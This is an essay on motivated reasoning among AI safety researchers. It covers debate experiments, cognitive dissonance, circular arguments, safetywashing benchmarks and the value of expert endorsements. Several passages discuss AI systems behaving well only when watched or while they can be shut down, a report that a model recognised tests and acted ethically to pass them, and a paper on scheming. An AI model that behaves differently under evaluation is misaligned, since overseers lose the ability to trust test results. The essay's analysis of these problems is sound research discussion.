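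People in AI safety may study the evidence before or after they have an incentive to favor one side. Someone who followed the dispute over the sharp left turn for years before being offered a job is like a participant who read the file before learning which side she was on. A graduate who joins a company knowing little about the dispute, and picks up her opinions from colleagues, is like a participant who learned her side first. If the experimental results apply here, the graduate's beliefs are more likely to be distorted. Karl already had a view when he arrived, which should have protected him somewhat. But new papers and arguments kept coming out over the next two years, and he was an employee when he read them all.

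### Debaters who believed their own speeches

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether such effects also occur outside the laboratory, among people who argue often and care about doing it well. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, two of them online. The organisers randomly assign each debater to argue for or against a motion, so debaters' prior beliefs can't explain which side they were on. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up.

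For each motion, the researchers wrote factual statements that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters estimated the probability that each statement was true, and more accurate estimates raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

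Before the debaters learned their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, each side had come to think that the facts favoured it, and their beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also asked how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win most of the debates in the other rooms, where a debater's own skill could not affect the result. The two sides' answers differed by about 6 points. The debaters' willingness to donate to a charity linked to the motion hardly changed before the debate, though a small difference appeared afterwards.

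The debaters then argued for an hour and heard both sides, but the gap in their factual beliefs was still 5 points afterwards. They had evidently listened, because they could name more arguments for the other side than before. On the second day of the online tournaments, 80% of the gap left after the debates remained.

All these effects are modest, averaging about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies. Those studies may have used unusually divisive topics or been published because their results were striking. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much as the others on the factual questions, but their confidence that their side was stronger shifted just as much.

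The bias seems to have come partly from the preparation. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and didn't account for having looked mainly for those. Someone who spends a month on a grant application, explaining how her project reduces the risk of catastrophe, does much the same thing for longer. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side, and a grant committee may likewise respond better to an applicant who believes what she says.

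### One dollar or twenty

Cognitive dissonance, a much older theory, gives a different reason why people come to believe what they say. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task, then paid some of them to tell another person that it was enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated the task from −5 to 5. With 20 students in each group, the average rating was −0.45 among those who had not lied, −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie, and 1.35 among those paid only $1.

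Festinger and Carlsmith's explanation was that $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie and $1 is not. A student who lied for $1 knows that the task was dull and that he called it fun for almost nothing. These thoughts conflict, and he can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the task was quite fun after all. Kunda reports that later psychologists narrowed the theory. They held that people feel this discomfort only when they freely choose to do something whose bad consequences they could foresee, because such a choice threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent.

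If the theory is right, high pay partly protects a researcher's judgement. Ruth can tell herself that she does the tests because the job is pleasant and the salary is good. A researcher who took a large pay cut to join a small non-profit can't explain her choice that way, so she has more need to believe that the work is vital. In the commission experiments, however, the promise of money distorted people's judgement. Anthropic's shares could in principle both protect judgement and distort it, since they are generous pay and also a stake in the company's success.

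The evidence for dissonance has weakened, however. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested it on 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse. Others wrote the same kind of essay without being offered much choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral. According to the theory, the people who chose freely should have changed their opinions more than those who had little choice. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups.

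They did find that people who had argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who had written the neutral essay. Arguing for a view seems to pull people toward it, as it did with the debaters. The free choice that was supposed to produce the discomfort made no detectable difference. This also weakens part of Kunda's case, because Kunda had cited the supposed importance of free choice as evidence that simpler explanations couldn't account for the results. The test followed a later experiment from the same tradition and did not vary payment, so it leaves open whether paying people a dollar changes their minds more than paying them twenty. Karl, though, may have changed his mind without any inner conflict, simply by explaining to visitors, month after month, why his tests matter.

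### Workers who think a dangerous job is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied dissonance to employment in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs tend to last once adopted. In their main example, people work in a dangerous industry. Constant fear is unpleasant, so they come to believe that the job is safe. The belief harms them later, when new safety equipment goes on sale and they don't buy it because they see no need for it.

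This model is theoretical, and it could hold even if the laboratory evidence for dissonance proved unreliable, as long as people have some other way to adopt a comfortable belief. Karl's equivalent of the safety equipment is a better project that he passes up.

A simple formula, invented here as an illustration and much cruder than Akerlof and Dickens's model, makes the trade-off easier to see. Let *p* be the probability a researcher gives to the claim that her work addresses the hard parts, and let *p*₀ be the probability she would give if she had nothing to gain from the answer. Believing the claim brings her a benefit of *b* × *p*, in pride, say, or in ease with funders. Being wrong costs her (*c*/2) × (*p* − *p*₀)², so small errors are cheap and large ones are expensive. She "chooses" the belief that makes

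*b* × *p* − (*c*/2) × (*p* − *p*₀)²

as large as possible. The best point is where a little more belief would bring exactly as much extra benefit as extra cost, so *b* = *c* × (*p* − *p*₀), and therefore

*p* = *p*₀ + *b*/*c*.

Suppose an unbiased look at the evidence would give her a probability of 0.05, and *b*/*c* is 0.3. She will then believe the probability is 0.35, which is seven times too high. Her estimate would be 0.20 if being wrong harmed her twice as much, and 0.65 if it harmed her half as much.

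The important quantity is *c*, which counts only the harm a mistaken belief does to the person who holds it. A factory worker who wrongly thinks a machine is safe may lose a hand, but a researcher who wrongly thinks her tests address the hard parts of the problem will probably lose nothing for years, and may well keep her job longer. If her mistake contributes to a catastrophe, she will be harmed along with everyone else, but her own opinion will have made very little difference to how much she is harmed. So being wrong may do very little harm to the researcher herself, even though her work is the kind where mistakes matter most to other people.

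Likewise, the benefit *b* includes only what she gains by believing, so an ordinary salary adds nothing to it. The formula accounts for Kunda's dispassionate observer only if *c* also includes the strain of defending a poor argument. Ambiguous evidence would then lower *c* and allow more distortion. The formula also shifts the beliefs of everyone with the same *b*/*c* by the same amount, wherever they start, which can't be right for someone already close to certainty.

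The debating competitions roughly test whether people weigh costs in this way. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. If losing the prize had been the only cost of error, the larger prize should have cut the gap in factual beliefs from 7.5 points to less than 1. Instead, the gap with the larger prize was about 8 points. The gap in confidence did fall, from 9 points to 5, but this could easily have been chance. The debaters may have had little reason to care, because even with the larger prize their bias cost them only about €2 each on average. Still, they don't seem to have followed anything like the formula.

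### A habit instead of a choice

If people don't weigh up their beliefs like purchases, they may simply learn which thoughts feel good, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a system does more of whatever turned out better than expected and less of whatever turned out worse. This works well for plans, since someone who gets mauled by lions in Lion Country should make fewer plans to go there. It would be disastrous for eyesight, because seeing a lion is unpleasant, and a visual system that learned this way would learn not to see lions.

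Alexander supposes that the brain mostly keeps these two kinds of task apart, and that some newer tasks fall in between. A woman who suspects she is behind on her taxes can't train herself to believe she has paid them, since the tax office would soon write to correct her. But she can learn not to open her budgeting program, because she feels dread whenever she thinks of opening it. Deciding which sources to check, and how much weight to give each, is also partly a behaviour, and rewards can shape it. Alexander presents all this as speculation.

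This explanation fits Karl fairly well. He feels slightly worse each time he opens an essay that calls work like his irrelevant, and slightly better when he opens one that supports it. After two years, he has read many of the supportive ones. He never weighed the pros and cons, so a one-off prize for accuracy wouldn't have done much to stop him. If this is how it works, a long job should also distort beliefs more than 15 minutes of preparation, because it gives people far more chances to learn the habit.

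*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a short-sighted and a long-sighted planner in the same head. When someone playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening knows it is time for bed, the short-sighted planner wants to keep playing. It suggests reasons to continue, such as that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, until one satisfies the long-sighted planner. The essay uses this example to argue against a popular theory that people evolved to deceive themselves so that they could deceive others better, because a person alone with a computer game has nobody to convince. One commenter objected that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without any obvious short-term reward, unless the belief itself is the reward.

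The two theories differ on who in AI safety is most at risk. If self-deception exists mainly to persuade others, it should be worst among people who write grant applications and give talks, and a researcher who never has to justify her work should be fairly safe. If it is a habit of avoiding unpleasant thoughts, she could deceive herself too. The debaters' higher scores show that sincere belief can help with persuasion, but they can't show that this is why people deceive themselves.

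Another commenter, who had studied the brain mechanisms involved, pointed out that people seldom get feedback that corrects such habits on questions like how hard alignment is. The tax office eventually writes to people who haven't paid, but Karl would get no similar notice if he were wrong about alignment.

### Fifteen minutes and two years

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former cognitive bias researcher who now works on alignment, argues that small biases found in laboratory studies can compound, because people choose evidence, judge it, remember it and decide whose opinion counts, and each step affects the next. In typical studies, people rate evidence for their own side roughly 8–16% more favourably than people on the other side do, and they choose articles that support their views almost twice as often as articles that oppose them. If each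 of five steps tilted the balance by 10% in the same direction and the tilts multiplied, the total tilt would be about 60% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6). Nobody has measured this for a real career, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Surveys of people in real occupations cover much longer periods than the experiments do, but they can't easily separate the effects of a job from the traits of the people who chose it. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer (2012), in *Science or Science Fiction?*, analysed survey answers from 1,077 engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. The respondents had a scientific education, but the largest group to share a view was only 36%, who thought that people were causing climate change and supported regulation to limit it. More sceptical respondents were more likely to work in oil and gas.

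The survey can't show that working in the oil industry made anyone sceptical. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of an industry's staff doubt that people are changing the climate, compared with 20% of similar people elsewhere. If 30% of the staff would have doubted it even if they had never joined, then half of the gap comes from the job and half from the kind of people who chose it. A survey can measure the first two figures, but it can't measure what the staff would have believed if they had never joined. Age, politics and the opinions of neighbours could also affect both where people work and what they think about the climate.

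Studies of experienced negotiators have a similar problem. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were comparable for pay. They found that each side's idea of fairness leaned toward its own interests. Autor points out that the negotiators may have answered strategically, to support their bargaining position, which would make them closer to Tom than to Karl. Still, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) treats this study and another of trial lawyers as signs that professional experience doesn't make people immune to this bias.

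The closest thing to a long-running experiment concerns land instead of jobs. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study of squatters, some of whom gained legal ownership of their plots almost by chance. The new owners came to view markets more favourably than the squatters who gained nothing. Liking markets hadn't helped anyone get a title, so selection can't easily explain the difference. Motive may explain it, but so may experience, because owners learn things about property that their neighbours without titles don't.

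Karl's case has the same ambiguity. In two years he will have seen unpublished results and talked to people who know more than he does, and some of this should change his mind. A debater's assigned side is not evidence about whether the motion is true, so any change in her beliefs that comes from the assignment is a bias. But a job can provide evidence as well as rewards, and Karl may be unable to tell which of the two changed his mind.

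It is also unclear whether long jobs should affect experts more or less than debating affects debaters. Experts have much more at stake and much more time to build their case. But they have more time to run into facts that don't fit it, and unlike debaters, they can leave. Most of them chose their side, which the experiments deliberately prevented debaters from doing. Benson-Tilsen has remarked that people tend to adopt their employer's opinions. He calls this speculation, but the experiments make it reasonable speculation.

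## How an argument for relevance is built

Before Karl can believe that his tests address the hard parts, he needs an argument that would satisfy an outsider. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* uses an invented newcomer, Carol, to suggest where such arguments come from. She turns away from a hard problem first and finds her reasons afterwards.

### Carol and the cameras

Carol, like Alice, begins with eliciting latent knowledge. A talk announcement from Oregon State University quotes an example from the report that introduced the problem. An AI system predicts what cameras would show after each possible series of actions, and a planning program picks the series whose predicted footage looks best to people. But some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The prediction system may contain the information that the cameras are no longer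 reliable, but the predicted footage doesn't show this.

Engineers usually build something, watch it fail and fix it. They can't do that here, because a disaster and a success look the same on camera. Training doesn't help either, because a system rewarded for footage people like gets the same reward for tampering with the camera as for keeping everyone happy.

Carol eventually notices this, and she wonders for a moment whether she could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. In Wentworth's view, she is now thinking about the real problem for the first time. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she goes back by reflex to something easier. The reasons come later, and Wentworth lists four common ones:

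- She adds an assumption that simplifies the problem, and says that the problem would be impossible without it.
- She says that she isn't trying to solve the whole problem, but hopes that the easier version will be useful progress.
- She says that her work is only meant for the AI systems of the near future, which will hopefully solve the harder problems themselves.
- She never asks whether the easier problem helps with the real one, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth thinks this is the most common.

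He admits that he is guessing at what other people are thinking, and he offers no measurements. His closest thing to evidence is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt and, apparently, very reliably did the first thing on the list. One commenter doubted that researchers flinch in this way, since the field respects people who point out new difficulties. That may be true, but a researcher can earn respect for describing a difficulty and still spend the next two years working on something else.

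Wentworth also says that if someone argues Carol out of one reason, she will quickly find another. This makes his model hard to refute, because any reason she gives can count as a rationalisation. But the model does predict that people who lose the argument for a project will continue the project and justify it differently, and someone could look for this pattern in a series of grant applications from the same researcher.

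The first three reasons may also be good ones, since researchers in every field simplify problems, including the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that posed Carol's problem. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses two assumptions that it calls hopes: that extra sensors would reveal the tampering, and that hidden tampering would resemble the visible kind. It also gives cases that the centre thinks would defeat the proposals built on them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the problem unsolved in the worst case and adds that the worst case may never come up in practice. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes working out the normal reason why a diamond in a vault appears on camera, then checking in each new case whether it appears for that reason. This may not work, but it shows that a problem can look hopeless for a few seconds and still have a possible approach.

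A simplified problem is also easier to defend if the researcher has explained how it relates to the real one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to name a "North Star", a meaningful step toward making AGI go well, and then a "proxy task" that they can try on today's models. If success at the task wouldn't convince them that they had come closer to the North Star, they should choose a different task. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it is about to lie would do very well on some tests but miss any model that lied more carefully. Carol could work on an easier problem and pass this check, but she would have to answer the question that the fourth reason on Wentworth's list lets her avoid.

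### Why mistakes last

If a car company crashes a test car and the dummy's head goes through the windscreen, nobody at the company will go on believing that the airbag works. AI safety researchers seldom get such a clear answer. A system that behaves well only when it detects that people are watching can produce the same test results as one that always behaves well. A system that behaves well while people can shut it down may stop once they no longer can. The systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so researchers have to study weaker ones and hope that the results carry over.

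Anthropic ran into the first of these difficulties when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

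If Karl had run only the original tests, he would have seen a perfect score and probably felt that his work was going well. In this case his colleagues would have corrected him before the model's release, so there is some feedback. But they could do so because they had a way of working on the model's internals, and that method only partly removed the problem. Nobody knows what the rate would have been if the model had suspected nothing.

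Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's activity into pieces that people may be able to understand. The team found designs that reconstructed the activity more accurately, but it couldn't say how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. It now thinks it learned little about its main question in the first six months. It learned more once it tried the method on specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built with the method would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team then gave the method lower priority, though it still finds the method useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

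A team can find out that it was wrong if there is a task it could fail. Setting such a task is much harder when the claim is that a piece of work will help to control systems far more capable than people.

The existing evidence also supports opposite conclusions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Garriga-Alonso's conclusion led him to leave his job, so a wish to keep the job can't explain it, though he may still be wrong.

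### Four steps and a product

With so little feedback, the case for a project rests largely on its theory of change. Karl's might have four steps:

1. His tests find a real flaw in how the chatbot reasons about morality.
2. The company changes its training because of what he found.
3. The change still works in systems far more capable than people.
4. Nobody would have fixed the flaw in time without him.

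All four steps have to hold, so the chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps held. If Karl gives every step the same probability, the results are as follows.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |

Raising the estimate for each step from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the project look more than six times as valuable, and even raising it to 0.6 makes the project look twice as valuable. Someone who questioned Karl about a single step might find 0.8 a little hopeful but would hardly think he was being dishonest, and neither would Karl.

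A critic can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. She can split each of Karl's four steps in two, give each of the eight a chance of 0.8, which sounds generous, and get 0.17 instead of 0.41, though nothing about the project has changed. (If a whole step has a chance of 0.8, its two halves should get about 0.9 each.) She can also ignore other ways the work might help. Three independent routes with a 6% chance each give a 17% chance that at least one succeeds. A long chain of steps is therefore not evidence of self-deception, and the project may still be useful even when the product is low.

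The steps in a real case aren't equally likely, and one unlikely step can make the whole argument unlikely. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, Karl's third step might have a probability of 0.02. Even if the other three have a probability of 0.8 each, the product is only about 0.01. Karl can spend an afternoon discussing steps 1 and 2, which he knows well, and cover step 3 in a sentence.

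A researcher's optimism does the most harm if he applies it only to his own project. If he gave every step of every project a probability of 0.8, his estimates would all be too high, but he would still rank four-step projects in the right order. If he gives each step of his own four-step project 0.8 and each step of an equally likely four-step rival 0.5, he will turn down the rival even when its success would be worth several times as much.

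### What would have happened otherwise

In his fourth step, Karl compares the actual world with one in which he did something else. Every estimate of a person's impact needs such a comparison, but nobody can observe the other world, so people have some freedom in how they imagine it.

Suppose an engineer is considering a job that would do 10 units of good, by making a model safer, and 30 units of harm, by speeding up a dangerous race. (The units are arbitrary.) If nobody else would do the work, her taking the job makes the world worse by 20. But she thinks there is a 90% chance that someone else would take it and do the same harm. The value of her taking the job now depends on what that other person would be like:

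- If the other person would do the same good as well, she changes things only in the 10% of cases where the job would stay empty. The value is 0.1 × (10 − 30) = −2.
- If the other person would do none of the good, all of it is due to her, but only a tenth of the harm. The value is 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +7.

The thought that someone else would do the job anyway makes the harm look smaller in both cases. By itself it can't turn a harmful job into a good one, because it makes the good look smaller too. For the job to be good, she also needs to be better than her replacement. She may well be, and if so she should take the job. But this is flattering to believe, and she could easily get to +7 without noticing that she had assumed it, by applying the replacement argument to the harm and forgetting to apply it to the good.

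The 90% may also depend on people who reason as she does. Suppose only ten engineers could do the job, and all of them worry about the race. Each can truthfully say that one of the other nine would take it. But if all ten refused, nobody would do the work, so the argument fails for the group even though it is true of each engineer. The argument is stronger if the likely replacement doesn't share their worries and would take the job whatever they decided.

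Even if his tests do no harm, Karl can also choose what to compare them with. He can compare them with no tests at all, with the tests a colleague would have run in his place, or with the best other use of his time. They will look most valuable compared with no tests, which is also the easiest comparison to imagine.

### Stopping at a welcome answer

*The Bottom Line*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes two boxes at auction, one of which contains a diamond. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer. The owner of box B bids more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that points to B. The signs may all be real, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever they were, so the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. A curious person would first list the signs for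 both boxes, then write down a probability that depends on them.

Yudkowsky applies this to a driver who looks for reasons not to replace squealing brakes. The driver's safety depends on the rule that produced the decision, "Never repair anything expensive", and not on the reasons found afterwards.

A reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, defends people who start with a possible conclusion and then explore the arguments, as scientists do whenever they test a hypothesis. The exploration must still be able to change the conclusion. Karl can start by supposing that his tests address the hard parts, as long as he would give up that idea if the arguments went against it.

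He can also go wrong without ignoring any argument, by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose each new consideration is equally likely to count for or against his work. If he decides beforehand to look at five, there is a 50% chance that most will be in his favour. If he instead stops as soon as the favourable ones outnumber the unfavourable ones, there is a 69% chance that he will reach a favourable answer by the fifth. If he is willing to keep looking for long enough, he is almost certain to reach one.

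The opposite habit is to keep asking for more evidence when the answer is unwelcome. The statistician R. A. Fisher insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that a gene might cause both the cancer and the wish to smoke. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms. His objection was logically sound, and nobody can say how much of it was due to the money. A researcher who wants further studies, which may take ten years, before she will accept that her approach has failed may be equally sincere.

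Researchers have to stop looking at some point, and choosing a stopping rule before they know the answer avoids most of the bias. Google DeepMind's team, for example, tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. The researcher then looks for a task that would test what she has found, and moves on if she can't think of one.

### Any chance at all

Some people in AI safety defend their work by pointing out that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction is worth a great deal. The arithmetic is correct, since a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives on average, far more than most people save in their careers.

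The same eight billion lives are at stake in every project that might prevent extinction. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a rival project has a chance of one in a hundred thousand, it saves 80,000, so choosing the first means saving 72,000 fewer. The size of the stakes is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't help anyone choose between ways of working on it. Someone who stops at "there's a small chance that this helps" hasn't compared that chance with those of other projects.

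She has probably also left out the small chance that her work does harm. If that chance is two in a million, the project leads to 8,000 deaths on average. One grant-maker reported that the AI projects they investigated generally looked nearly as likely to do harm as good. Hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether a chance is one in a million or one in a billion, so an estimate of a project's value can be a thousand times too high without feeling wrong.

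A project can be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. The climate scientists Critch admired thought they would probably fail, but they had roughly estimated their chances and could compare them with something else.

### Arguments that go in circles

An argument for relevance can also be circular. A former OpenAI researcher gave two toy examples in August 2026. In the first, someone argues that training models on people's ratings of their answers is good alignment research because it uses up easy improvements now, which makes later progress less sudden. They say less sudden progress is good because it leaves more time for this kind of research, which is good because everyone knows it is good alignment research.

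The second example is a circular argument for trusting a company's leader. People take his hard work on building a larger model as evidence that he cares about alignment. They think the larger model was good for alignment because it put his company ahead of its rivals, and that the company ought to be ahead because it cares about alignment. Their evidence that the company cares is that it employs people like him.

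The circular reasoning is obvious when written out like this, but harder to see when the steps come up months apart or different people supply them. Each step may also be reasonable. Gradual progress could give researchers more time, and it may matter a great deal which company is ahead. But nobody has given a reason that would persuade an unconvinced person that the research works or that the leading company cares about safety.

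Beliefs can properly support one another, as the answers in a crossword do. If 5 across fits 3 down, a solver is right to be more confident of both. But answers that fit together are still wrong if they match none of the clues. For beliefs, the clues are evidence from outside the circle. For the first circle, that might be a result showing that the training still works when a model can mislead the people who rate it. For the second, it might be an occasion when the leader gave up something valuable for safety.

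The most common reason on Wentworth's list can become circular in this way without anyone stating an argument. Carol thinks her work is useful because her colleagues treat it as useful. They do so partly because they respect Carol and she has chosen to spend her time on it.

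## How private distortion damages shared knowledge

If Karl kept his belief to himself, it would do little harm beyond his own choice of projects. But funders, students and officials can't check every claim about AI safety, so they rely on people like him. The knowledge they all share is a commons, a little like a village pasture. Overgrazing damages a pasture, but knowledge doesn't wear out with use, so the danger is that people add bad claims to it. In both cases, whoever does the damage suffers only a small part of the harm.

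Even if nobody lies, Karl's belief can damage shared knowledge in at least five ways. It can broaden what labels such as "alignment research" cover, make expert endorsements weaker evidence, discourage people from criticising their employers, reassure outsiders who ought to worry, and send newcomers and money to the wrong problems.

### What counts as safety research

Suppose 300 people call their work "alignment research", and all of them work on the hard parts. Then 700 others who test and improve chatbots, including Karl, sincerely start calling their work that too. An official who counts alignment researchers will now find 1,000 and may think the field has more than tripled, although nobody new is working on the hard parts.

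Labels can also widen because broad ones are useful. People who disagree about what makes AI dangerous can campaign together for "AI safety" as long as nobody defines the term too closely.

Whether a piece of work deserves the label is often a matter of opinion, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of the question in *Safetywashing*. They examined safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI models, to see whether a better score means a model is safer or only more capable.

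They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. As each model's capabilities score, they used the single weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is about as closely tied to capability as another capability test.

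| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Fair treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |

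Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

The ETHICS result is awkward for Karl, who also tests answers to moral questions. If his tests behave like ETHICS, scores will rise whenever the company trains a more capable model, even if his work contributes nothing useful. He could truthfully show his manager rising scores every year. But the more capable models in the study did worse on the two benchmarks in the table that test what a model tends to do rather than what it knows about ethics.

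Ren and colleagues conclude that a property highly correlated with capabilities, even an important one, will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. They also suggest three reasons capabilities research gets labeled as safety research: people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants. We can't tell from the correlations how often each of these happens, or how often the people involved have fooled themselves.

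Benson-Tilsen might welcome the finding but would be unlikely to welcome the conclusion, because Ren and colleagues think abstract theorising about alignment is a bad guide to research. Their list of "dubious intuitive arguments" includes the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment, which is the basis of Soares's sharp left turn. Both sides think the label is applied too broadly, and each would remove it from some of the other's work.

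Later studies support the main finding but also complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, and the findings held for models from before and after October 2024. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, the relation to capability was strongly negative. More capable models tended to do worse on these tests, so a company couldn't use them to present greater capability as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues also point out that a concept like bias may have several separate parts, so good tests of it could disagree.

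The link with capability can depend on how researchers score a single test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The test's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although they could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

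On R-Judge, models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records they recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A researcher could therefore truthfully describe R-Judge as closely tied to capability or as nearly independent of it. If she hopes for one of these answers, she can defensibly choose the measure that supports it.

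Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks their designers defined in advance. Only two test for entirely unforeseen risks. If Soares is right that the worst failures will occur in situations unlike any test, nearly all of these benchmarks would miss them. Tests for known dangers are much easier to write, so this pattern needn't be a sign of self-deception.

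### What an endorsement is worth

Most people judge a technical approach by what experts think of it. Suppose an expert endorses an approach with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. Her endorsement then multiplies the odds that the approach is sound by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Someone who initially gave the approach a 10% chance of being sound would end up almost certain that it is.

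Now suppose the experts' jobs depend on the approach, and this raises each expert's chance of endorsing an unsound one to 0.7. Each endorsement now multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and ten multiply them by 3.8. The same listener would go from 10% to about 30%. Ten of these experts provide slightly less evidence than one of the original experts.

This assumes that the listener knows about the incentives. If she doesn't, she will be misled as well as less informed. When an approach is unsound, on average seven of the ten experts will endorse it and three will decline. If she still gives each answer its old weight, she will multiply her odds by 4 for each endorsement and divide them by 4 for each refusal, which leaves them 256 times higher. Her confidence in an approach that doesn't work will rise from 10% to 97%. Had she known the true figures, it would have fallen to about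 8%.

Karl also makes his honest colleagues less believable. Suppose half of all experts have the distorted figures, and an outsider can't tell which half. Any given expert then has a 45% chance of endorsing an unsound approach, compared with 80% for a sound one, so an endorsement multiplies the odds that an approach is sound by 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8. Ruth's endorsement should multiply them by 4, but she can't easily prove that her figures aren't distorted. The assumption of one half may be close to the truth. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that leading AI companies employ more than half of the field's talent, though working at a company doesn't show that someone's judgement is distorted.

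Distortion also makes criticism stronger evidence than praise. An expert with the distorted figures declines to endorse a sound approach with probability 0.2 and an unsound one with probability 0.3, so a refusal divides the odds that the approach is sound by 1.5. This cancels out about three endorsements. Keeping one critic quiet therefore removes more evidence than keeping one supporter quiet.

Incentives can also favour pessimism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that concerned researchers from a tight-knit community may read too much into apparent signs of scheming, and compares them with the scientists who overestimated apes' grasp of language about fifty years ago. If a researcher has built her reputation on a danger, her warnings are weaker evidence for the same reason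 that Karl's reassurances are.

### When experts copy one another

The figure of a million also requires that the ten experts reach their opinions independently. Suppose instead that they announce their opinions in turn and each hears the earlier ones. Each has studied the approach privately and formed an impression that is favourable with probability 0.8 if the approach is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. Before studying it, everyone thought the approach was as likely to be sound as not.

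The first expert announces her impression. If the second has the opposite impression, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he follows his own. So if both endorse the approach, both had favourable impressions, and the odds are 16 to 1. Even if the third expert has an unfavourable impression, the odds only fall to 4 to 1, so she sensibly endorses it too. Others therefore can't infer her impression from her endorsement, which leaves the fourth expert in the same position as she was, and likewise each expert after that. All seven will endorse the approach whatever they privately think. The ten endorsements an outsider sees therefore multiply the odds by only 16. Economists call this an information cascade.

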